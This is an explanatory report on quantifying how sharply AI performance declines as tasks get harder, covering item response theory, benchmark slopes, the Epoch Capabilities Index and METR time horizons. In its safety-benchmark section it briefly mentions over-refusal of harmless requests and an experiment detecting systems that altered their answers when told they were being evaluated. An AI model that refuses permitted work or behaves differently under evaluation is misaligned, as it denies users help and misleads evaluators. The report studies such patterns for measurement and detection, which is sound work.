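# Measuring how steeply AI performance falls as tasks get harder

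## What it means for performance to fall steeply or gradually

Evaluators usually sum up an AI system's performance on a set of tasks as the share it completes. That number doesn't show how difficult the failed tasks were. Two systems can complete the same share even if one completes nearly everything below a certain difficulty and almost nothing above it, while the other gets gradually worse over a wide range of difficulty. The table gives an invented example, with difficulty measured in human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to complete the task.

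| Human time | 7.5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 50% |
| System B | 68% | 62% | 56% | 50% | 44% | 38% | 32% | 50% |

Plotting either row gives a success curve, which shows how the probability that one system succeeds changes with task difficulty. System A's curve is steep, so someone who knew it could give A quarter-hour tasks with some confidence and would avoid giving it four-hour tasks. System B's curve is gradual, and the table contains no task length at which one could safely assume that B will succeed or that it will fail.

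*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) made the same point with 24 questions of low, medium and high difficulty. Two agents each answered 62.5% correctly. One was reliable on the easy questions and dropped off sharply after that, while the other did about equally well at every level. The paper treats the position of the fall ("capability") and its sharpness ("generality") as separate properties of an agent. Measuring the position is routine, but the sharpness is harder to measure, partly because the standard statistical model of test results doesn't include it.

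### Item response theory

That standard model comes from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties. Both must be estimated together because neither can be observed directly, since a low score can mean a weak test-taker or a hard test.

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks produce the same kind of table as school exams, with AI systems in place of students. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* describes a collection of these tables, some of them large. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, has 134 systems and 500 tasks, and the one for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 48 systems and 12,257 questions.

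The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It has one number for each test-taker, the ability θ, and one for each question, the difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. The log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) equal ability minus difficulty, θ − b.

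The textbook chapter Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that, under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the data provide about a test-taker's ability, regardless of which questions were answered correctly. If Systems A and B complete the same number of tasks from the same set, the model therefore assigns them the same ability and predicts the same chance of success for both on every task, so its predictions don't show the difference in the table.

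The two-parameter logistic model adds a second number for each question, its discrimination a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, written a, is how sharply a question separates slightly weaker from slightly stronger test-takers. If one test-taker is half a unit below a question's difficulty and another is half a unit above, their chances of answering correctly with a = 0.5 are 44% and 56%, so the question barely separates them. With a = 2, their chances are 27% and 73%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a tradeoff in which a question with high discrimination is very informative about abilities near its own difficulty, while one with low discrimination gives cruder information over a wider range.

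Two more parameters handle the ends of the curve. On a four-option multiple-choice question even a hopeless test-taker is right about a quarter of the time, so the three-parameter model adds a floor c, the guessing parameter. A four-parameter version also has a ceiling d, the success rate of a test-taker of unlimited ability:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Errors in a test can cause a ceiling below 100%. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematical word problems, contain errors. For one of these questions, the marking scheme accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A ceiling can also come from lapses, which are failures on tasks far below a system's 50% point (the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time).

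If a system's success rate has a ceiling and the fitted curve leaves it out, performance will seem to fall more gradually than it does. Suppose occasional lapses limit System A to a 95% success rate, even on very easy tasks. On 7.5-minute tasks, which are three doublings below its 50% point, its log-odds of success are then about 2.9 instead of 6. A curve without a ceiling can match 2.9 only if its slope is roughly half the true slope. Leaving out a guessing floor has the same effect at the hard end.

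### Discrimination and a system's own slope

Discrimination is easy to confuse with the steepness of System A's curve. Discrimination is the rate at which success on a single question rises as test-takers become more able, so it is a property of the question. The slope of a success curve is a property of an AI system, and measures how quickly that system's log-odds of success fall as tasks get harder.

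IRT in its usual form estimates the discrimination of questions. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note, IRT models typically have up to three parameters for each question and only one, ability, for each test-taker. If every question has the same discrimination, the success curve of every system falls with exactly that slope. If discriminations differ, the success curves become ragged, but two systems with the same ability still have the same predicted chance on every question. Letting systems differ in steepness takes a second number for each of them:

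log-odds of success = s(θ − b)

Here s is the slope, and it belongs to the system.

Researchers who study the senses have long measured slopes of this kind. In a typical psychophysics experiment, a listener hears hundreds of pairs of tones that differ by a known number of hertz and says which tone in each pair is higher. The graph of the share of correct answers against the size of the difference is the listener's psychometric function. Its threshold and slope both describe the listener.

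In 1941 the psychologist Charles Mosier proposed treating mental tests the same way, with the difficulty of a question as the physical stimulus. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, reports that Mosier scored tests by finding each person's threshold difficulty, and that these scores were less reliable than a count of correct answers. David Weiss later arrived at the idea independently and named the graph the person characteristic curve. In 1983 Trabin and Weiss used it to check whether real people's answers fit IRT.

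In practice, the curve was always hard to measure because there was too little data. A person answers each question once, so the raw results are a string of ones and zeros. To see the curve's shape, a researcher has to pool questions of similar difficulty or people with similar scores.

Carroll wanted to know whether steepness differs between abilities. He expected sensory abilities, such as telling pitches apart, to give steep curves, and bodies of knowledge, such as vocabulary or history, to give gradual ones. He estimated a slope of 0.66, which he called relatively gradual, for a vocabulary test taken by 143 university students. He then analysed answers from 1,800 people on three subtests of an intelligence battery (picture vocabulary, concept formation and visual closure). The subtests had different slopes, and the differences persisted across eight subsamples of 225 people, despite some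 variation. This is decent evidence that, in humans, steepness varies with the kind of task. It can't show whether one person's curve is steeper than another's, because Carroll's method assumes a single slope for everyone who takes a test.

The idea remained a minor topic in the field. De Ayala (2022), in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, covers the person response function in an appendix headed "Miscellanea". *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* introduced the function to AI as the "agent characteristic curve", which is the same as a success curve.

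A person who sees a question twice remembers it, but an evaluator can put the same question to a language model a hundred times with no memory carried over between attempts. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter stresses that evaluators can therefore measure a language model's chance of success on a single question, whereas human testing can only infer a person's chance through a statistical model. In this respect AI evaluation is more like psychophysics than like an exam, but it lacks a scale of difficulty that is independent of the answers, as hertz is for the frequency of a tone.

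### Why steepness needs an outside scale

Right and wrong answers alone cannot determine the slope. If a system has ability 3, a question has difficulty 1 and the slope is 1, the log-odds of success are 1 × (3 − 1) = 2. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slope leaves the log-odds unchanged, at 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. The same is true for every system and question, so no number of test results could distinguish the two versions.

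IRT programs set the unit of the ability scale by convention, usually by fixing the standard deviation of the test-takers' abilities at 1. The slope then depends on who else took the test. Carroll's 0.66 is a slope per standard deviation of ability among the students in his sample. If the sample had been more varied, a standard deviation would have been a larger difference in ability, and the same students would have had a steeper slope. Similarly, adding very weak models to a benchmark table raises the estimated slopes of all the others.

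Stretching the scale preserves the ratio between two systems' slopes, but more general relabelling does not. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, cites a result that goes back to the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1975, that any relabelling of an IRT scale that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. Such a relabelling can also change the shape of every curve.

How steeply performance appears to fall depends on the scale used for difficulty. Suppose difficulty is measured by how long tasks take humans, and a system succeeds 90% of the time on five-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 10% on tasks of nearly thirteen hours. On an axis that counts doublings of task length, the fall is symmetrical, with about 3.7 doublings on either side of the 50% point. On an axis that counts minutes, the first half of the fall takes 55 minutes and the second half takes more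 than eleven hours, so the same results look like a sharp drop followed by a long, gradual decline. A scale that compressed all the difficulties at which the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails into a narrow range would turn the curve into something close to a step.

Some comparisons of steepness hold on any difficulty scale that keeps the tasks in the same order. For example, if systems A and B have the same 50% point, and the range over which A falls from 90% to 10% lies entirely inside B's range, then A is steeper on every such scale. But if the two ranges do not overlap, stretching one end of the scale can make either system the steeper one. Claims that newer and stronger systems fall more steeply than old ones often compare systems whose ranges do not overlap, and those claims are only as reliable as the difficulty scale they use.

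An outside scale measures difficulty by something other than the test-takers' answers, such as how long people take, the number of moves a puzzle requires or ratings of what a task demands. This fixes the unit, so slopes from different studies can be compared. It does not guarantee that the spacing is right. For example, researchers who count time in doublings are choosing to treat the step from one minute to two as equal to the step from four hours to eight.

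Hernández-Orallo's own test shows how much such choices can affect the result. Its questions are sequences for a language model to continue. To measure a sequence's difficulty, the test uses hints that let a small reference model continue it correctly. The difficulty, in bits, is roughly the smallest total of a hint's information content and a term for how much text the reference model generates on the way. Hernández-Orallo fitted logistic success curves to twelve language models and reported how many bits of added difficulty lower each model's success rate from two-thirds to one-third. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 88, 61 or 53 bits, depending on which of three small models served as the reference. The 88 is the least well supported, because that curve reaches one-third success well beyond the hardest question on its scale.

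Changing the reference model also changed the order of the systems. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, performance fell over a range of 55 bits for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 35 bits for the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With Phi-4-reasoning, the ranges were 35 and 54 bits. The two scales use different sets of questions, one of 51 and the other of 38, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the scale did not settle which system's performance falls more steeply, although bits seem like a highly objective unit.

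### From slope to width

With a scale in place, a slope translates directly into a range of difficulties. For human time, the logistic success curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(x − x₅₀)))

where x is the number of doublings of task length, counted from any fixed starting length, x₅₀ is the 50% point and s is the slope per doubling. At 90% success the log-odds are the logarithm of 9, or 2.197. At 10% they are −2.197. The system therefore loses 4.39 units of log-odds between the two, at a rate of s per doubling, and the 90%-to-10% range is 4.39 / s doublings wide. The table applies this to three slopes, for a system whose 50% point is one hour.

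| Slope per doubling | 90%-to-10% range | Ratio of task lengths | 90% success at | 80% success at | 10% success at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.6 doublings | about 195,000 | 8 seconds | 77 seconds | 442 hours |
| 0.6 | 7.3 doublings | about 160 | 4.7 minutes | 12 minutes | 12.7 hours |
| 2 | 2.2 doublings | about 4.6 | 28 minutes | 37 minutes | 2.1 hours |

System A has a slope of 2 and System B has a slope of 0.25. All three systems in the table would have the same 50% "time horizon", a measure that the evaluation group METR popularized, but the longest task they complete 80% of the time ranges from about a minute to more than half an hour.

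The top row also calls for some caution, because hardly any set of tasks runs from eight seconds to eleven working weeks. When a fitted slope is that low, the data cover only the middle of the curve, and the figures for 90% and 10% depend on the logistic shape continuing beyond the data.

Units are a common source of error. Some papers measure task length in natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87 per log unit, or 2.0 per tenfold increase in length. Definitions of width also differ. Hernández-Orallo's two-thirds-to-one-third range is 1.39 / s, and multiplying it by about 3.2 makes it comparable with a 90%-to-10% range.

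Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compute a width without assuming that the success curve is logistic. They use the area under the curve and the average difficulty of the tasks on which the system succeeds. For a perfect step, that average is half the area, and the width is zero. The width grows as success shifts from easier tasks to harder ones. They prove that when the curve has the shape of a normal distribution, the width equals the distribution's standard deviation. For a logistic curve, the width is 1.81 / s, or about 0.9 doublings for a slope of 2.

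### How averaging flattens a curve

A success curve for real tasks is nearly always an average. Tasks that take a person an hour are not all equally hard for an AI system, and each point on the curve combines easy ones with hard ones. This averaging makes the curve more gradual than the individual curves it combines.

Suppose a system has a slope of 2 on two kinds of work, but its 50% point is 15 minutes on database tasks and four hours on web-page tasks. An evaluator who mixes the two in equal numbers finds 75% success at 15 minutes, 50% at one hour and 25% at four hours. Success on the mixture takes four doublings of task length to fall from 75% to 25%, while success on each kind of work alone takes 1.1. The one-hour figure is also misleading, because the system completes 98% of the web-page tasks of that length and 2% of the database tasks. The agent in the 24-question example had a flat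 curve for the same reason, because it failed every question from one of four subject areas, whatever the difficulty.

With many kinds of task the 50% points form a distribution. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ doublings, and every task has a curve of slope s, the average curve is close to a logistic one with the lower slope

s / √(1 + πs²σ²/8)

If σ = 2, about two-thirds of the tasks have 50% points within a factor of four of the typical one. If s is also 2, the expression under the root is 1 + 6.28 = 7.28, and the slope of the average curve is 2 / √7.28, or about 0.74. The 90%-to-10% range widens from 2.2 doublings to nearly six. The width measure that assumes no shape also increases. The individual curves contribute 0.9 doublings and the differences between tasks contribute 2, and because their squares add, the total width is √(0.9² + 2²), or about 2.2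 doublings. Pooling several AI systems with different 50% points also makes the curve more gradual, which is one reason to fit each system separately.

The flattening is very hard to reverse. If each task's curve were vertical, with certain success on one side and certain failure on the other, the same variation between tasks would still give an average slope of 0.80. An evaluator who finds an average slope of 0.74 can therefore hardly tell whether the individual curves have a slope of 2 or are close to vertical. The same average could also come from tasks that do not differ at all, each with a gradual slope of 0.74. The shape of the average curve hardly helps, because it is much the same in all these cases.

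Running each task several times can show whether a system has about the same chance of success on every task of a given length, or almost always completes some and almost always fails others. Suppose the system averages 50% on tasks of that length. If those tasks are equally difficult, the system should complete each one in about half of its attempts. If each task instead has an individual slope of 2, and difficulty varies between tasks with a standard deviation of two doublings of length, the success rate would be above 90% or below 10% on about 58% of the tasks. A benchmark that runs each task once and publishes the average cannot distinguish between these cases.

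## Slopes fitted to benchmark questions and whole benchmarks

Researchers have fitted IRT to machine-learning systems for about ten years. The earliest examples cited in *py-irt* (2022), a paper on a software library for fitting IRT models, date from 2016. That year, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined what the theory's parameters mean for machine-learning programs, and Lalor, Wu and Yu used people's answers to build a scale for evaluating language-processing software. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), Lalor, Wu and Yu replaced the people with an "artificial crowd" of neural networks and compared the resulting question parameters with those from people's answers.

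Most later studies use IRT to shorten benchmarks or find bad questions. Their fits also produce thousands of discrimination estimates. Although these estimates describe questions and not AI systems, they are the closest this literature has to a measured slope.

### Discrimination of individual questions

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They fitted each benchmark separately, because a single fit to all six gave worse results. Their aim was to test systems with fewer questions, and discrimination matters for this because of how much each answer reveals. Under the two-parameter model, the information that a question gives about a test-taker's ability is

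information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the discrimination and P is the test-taker's chance of a correct answer. The information is greatest, at a²/4, when that chance is 50%. At that point, one question with a discrimination of 2 is worth sixteen questions with a discrimination of 0.5.

Hofmann and colleagues' method re-estimates a system's ability after every answer and then picks the most informative question left. They tried it on six language models at many stages of training, using the results on one benchmark to predict each system's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by about 10 places on average, compared with 20 for an earlier method with the same number of questions. The discrimination estimates therefore contain usable information. However, many of the questions with low discrimination had a wrong answer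 in the key. Stronger systems gain little on such a question, so its curve is flat because of the error in the key rather than how AI systems fail.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) applied the same model to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They gave 29 language models 513 multiple-choice questions and dropped 85 that every system got wrong, which left 428. The median discrimination was 1.49. At that value, a system one unit above a question's difficulty has an 82% chance of answering correctly, and a system one unit below has an 18% chance. Individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5, where the researchers capped them. Between 14% and 26% of the questions exceeded that cap, depending on the fitting procedure's random starting values.

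Median discrimination also differed by subject, at 2.63 for computer science and AI and 0.77 for engineering. This is weak evidence that performance falls more sharply in computer science than in engineering. Engineering makes up only about 4% of the full exam, so its median probably depends on few questions. Guessing may also have lowered the engineering median. The questions had between 2 and 21 options and the systems averaged 17% correct, so lucky guesses could be a large share of the correct answers, and the two-parameter model has no floor to account for them. Engineering was also the hardest subject, and guesses distort the curves of hard questions most.

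The largest of these studies, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable questions in total. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth. An answer counts as "correct" if it earns credit on the benchmark, so on a benchmark of harmful requests "ability" roughly means readiness to refuse.

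Discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks. To test whether this variation could be chance, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a statistical model that gives each question its own discrimination with one that gives all questions the same value. The tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. By one standard criterion, adding a guessing floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, and adding a ceiling as well improved it on none.

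This is good evidence that questions differ in how sharply they separate systems, and that the Rasch model is too simple for these benchmarks. It's much harder to tell which questions separate them most sharply.

### Why discrimination is harder to estimate than ability

Sharma and colleagues had 12,412 answers. They estimated each system's ability from 428 of them, but each question's discrimination from only 29.

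Suppose an evaluator knew the 29 systems' abilities exactly, and they followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a question of middling difficulty with a true discrimination of 1.5, the standard error of the estimated discrimination would be about 0.6, so an estimate anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7 would be unsurprising. With 192 systems, the standard error would still be 0.24. Suppose instead that the evaluator knew the questions' parameters and wanted to estimate an average system's ability. If all 428 questions had a discrimination of 1.5 and their difficulties varied as much as the abilities do, the standard error would be about 0.08. A ranking of systems needs only the abilities, and errors in individual questions largely cancel out over hundreds of them.

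Some slopes cannot be estimated. If every system above a certain ability answers a question correctly and every system below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. This happens easily with few systems. At an average accuracy of 17%, only about five of the 29 systems answer a typical question correctly, and the estimate is infinite if those are the five most able systems. That is why Sharma and colleagues needed a cap. When they repeated the fit from different starting values, the parameter values changed, but the same systems ranked highest and the same subjects had the highest and lowest discrimination.

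Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their systems at random into two halves, fitted the model to each half, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, so their high ranking in the first half was partly luck. When the researchers added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards the middle, these shares rose to 68% and 76%. With so few systems, however, the new estimates depend partly on the priors.

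Real data can't show how far an estimate is from the truth, because nobody knows the true values. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, therefore used simulations. They took realistic question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial tables of answers under three IRT models. They then compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions:

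- marginal maximum likelihood, a standard method in educational testing
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network with a "pseudo-Siamese" design

The neural network comes from Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, who fitted it to just 12 language models on 11 benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical tools can become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results when there were few systems or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Abilities of AI systems are often skewed or clustered. The unreliable results included rankings as well as estimates for individual questions, even though rankings are easier to estimate than discrimination.

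Even a precise estimate may apply only to one version of a question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used two translated benchmarks. One has 250 mathematical word problems in each of 11 languages, and the other has 400 questions from a general knowledge test in each of seven. About a hundred language models answered the questions in each benchmark. If discrimination were a property of the underlying problem, it should change little when the problem is translated.

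With the two-parameter model, the average rank correlation of difficulty between pairs of languages was 0.48 for the mathematics problems and 0.47 for the knowledge questions. For discrimination, it was about 0.10 on both. A question that separates systems sharply in English is therefore only slightly more likely than other questions to do so in Swahili. Estimation error doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the estimates agreed well when Dhar and colleagues split the systems into halves and refitted the model to each half within a single language.

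This can lead to a worse choice of questions. Dhar and colleagues used the fits to choose half of the questions in each set, then checked whether that half ranked new systems as the full set did. On the knowledge test, choosing by difficulty alone gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full set, but choosing by both difficulty and discrimination lowered it to 0.83. Hofmann and colleagues did benefit from using discrimination, possibly because they matched the questions to each system. Dhar and colleagues chose a fixed set of the questions most informative about an average system, which may measure very strong or very weak systems poorly.

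### Systems that succeed on different questions

The two-parameter model also assumes that a system with higher ability has a better chance on every question. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that this can be false, using 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two large systems, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects.

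Some of the differences had little to do with skill. Two versions of a smaller system, Mistral 7B, scored almost the same on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One scored about 30 percentage points higher when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points higher when it was C. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each system's score. Removing that contribution moved two systems whose totals differed by 14 answers hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings.

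Differences of this kind can lower a question's discrimination. If success depends partly on a tendency to choose answer A, it depends less on general ability, so the question's curve is flatter. They can also flatten the success curve of a single system. A system that tends to choose A will get some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong, so its performance will seem to fall gradually even if its reasoning fails abruptly at a certain level of difficulty.

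Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used "person fit", a statistic that comes closer to describing how an individual system fails. It measures how probable a system's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A system that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a low value. For only some of the questions, the researchers told systems that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Person fit flagged at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary systems.

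A system with an unusually gradual success curve should also get a low value, because it fails more easy questions and passes more hard ones than the IRT model predicts. But a system with unusual strengths and weaknesses, such as OpenBuddy or Smaug, would get a low value too, so the statistic alone can't identify a gradual curve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many benchmarks publish only a system's average score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the two-parameter model to such data by treating a whole benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1:

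expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

Few systems have been tested on the same benchmarks, so the method relies on overlaps. If two systems were tested on one benchmark, and one of them was also tested on a harder benchmark with a third system, all three can go on the same scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors. As with ordinary IRT, stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

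The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and leaves out systems with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Finally, Epoch AI converts the results to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

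Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark slope per index point | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
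| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points. An improvement of that size is more than enough to raise a model's score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but not on WeirdML.

Scores that Epoch AI published in 2025 allow a rough comparison of two mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, LLaMA-13B scored 21% with an index value of 101, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82% with a value of 122. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick scored 21% at 134, and o4-mini scored 82% at 144. The rise from 21% to 82% took 21 index points on GSM8K and 10 on OTIS Mock AIME, so the harder benchmark was about twice as steep. Other pairs of systems give different figures because scores don't rise steadily with the index value. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored 35% on GSM8K with a value of 85,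 which is a higher score than LLaMA-13B's at a lower index value.

Very hard benchmarks give less reliable slopes while they are new. In the same data, no system scored above 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, so the upper part of its curve was an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for the same reason.

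### What a benchmark's slope measures

A high benchmark slope means that a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. This could happen because success on each question changes abruptly as systems improve, or because the questions are all about equally hard. Both factors affect the slope, because averaging over questions of different difficulty flattens the curve. Ho and colleagues describe the slope as controlling the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks, which leaves out how abruptly success changes on each question.

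The averaging formula from the previous section shows how much the spread in question difficulty could explain. Suppose success on every question were a perfect step, so that each system either always or never answered it correctly. If the questions' difficulties followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ index points, the benchmark's slope would be about 1.6 / σ. WeirdML's slope of 0.08 would then require a standard deviation of 20 points, and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 would require 7.6 points. At the opposite extreme, all the questions within each benchmark could be equally difficult, with success on each changing gradually at the same slope as the benchmark. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations. Answers to individual questions would help, but Ho and colleagues point out that these aren't available for many benchmarks.

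Scoring also matters, because partial credit can make a benchmark's score rise gradually even if full success arrives suddenly. Several benchmarks in the index don't simply count completed tasks. WeirdML reports average accuracy, Balrog (a set of games) reports average progress, and a creative-writing benchmark uses rubric marks.

Specialization is another possible cause of a low slope. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B did far better on GSM8K than expected from its index value. When some weak systems score unexpectedly high and some strong ones unexpectedly low, scores depend less on the index and the fitted curve becomes flatter.

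Like ordinary IRT, the index has no parameter for a system's own steepness. A system whose performance falls unusually gradually would do better than predicted on hard benchmarks and worse on easy ones. Ho and colleagues compared predictions with actual scores, but the discrepancies they discuss concern subject matter. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Anyone looking for differences in steepness would first have to remove the effects of specialization.

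### A scale with no natural unit

Epoch AI's slopes are rates per index point, so they depend on a point meaning the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary but linear, and says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. One objection is that the formula, not the data, makes these rises equal.

The logistic formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which the score rises linearly with capability up to 100%, which makes the first gain more than three times as large as the second. The two formulas predicted benchmark scores about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would at best rank the systems, without showing how far apart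 they are.

Some comparisons hold despite this objection. Expected scores go from 20% to 80% between about 139 and 152 on ARC-AGI, and between about 128 and 163 on WeirdML. Because ARC-AGI's range lies inside WeirdML's, ARC-AGI is steeper however one stretches the scale. The comparison between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME is weaker because their ranges don't overlap.

Filtering out easy questions adds to the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, kept only questions that the language models of the time could not reliably answer. Removing the easiest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which tends to make a benchmark's slope steeper. If new benchmarks are filtered more strictly than older ones, benchmark slopes will rise even if AI systems fail in the same way as before.

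One can anchor the scale to something outside the benchmarks, such as human time. Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons explained 85% of the variation in the horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the log-odds of the expected score rise by about 1 on ARC-AGI and 0.4 on WeirdML each time a system's horizon doubles. These figures are easier to interpret than slopes per index point, but they are still slopes of benchmarks, and the conversion depends on the relation staying linear. Epoch AI warns that other quantities may not be linear in the index.

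Hernández-Orallo's test instead measures difficulty in bits. This measure is available before any person or AI system has solved a question, and adding new systems to the comparison doesn't change it. However, the method so far applies only to computer-generated sequences. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending it to small simulated worlds, but these would still be very different from work such as bug reports and legal briefs. For that kind of work, the time a skilled person needs is a more practical measure of difficulty.

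## METR's success curves for software tasks of different lengths

The best-known success curves on a human-time scale come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to track how the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows over time. METR's famous chart shows 50% horizons, each derived from a fitted success curve that also has a slope.

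### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts continuous scores to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance.

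METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks and timed them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR had no usable human times, as with 21 tasks in the original suite, it used estimates.

Each AI system attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a separate logistic curve to each system's results, choosing the 50% point and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks come in families of similar problems, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a standalone task, instead of 16 times.

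Unlike standard IRT, the method takes difficulty from human times and gives each system its own slope.

The 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon and the slope. At 80% success the log-odds are the logarithm of 4, or 1.386, and at 50% they are zero. A system with slope s per doubling gains 1.386 units of log-odds when tasks become 1.386 / s doublings shorter, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.386 / s)

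With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. At that slope, OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 0.69 and 0.54.

The same formula gives horizons for higher success rates, but METR doesn't publish them. At a slope of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require many more very short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

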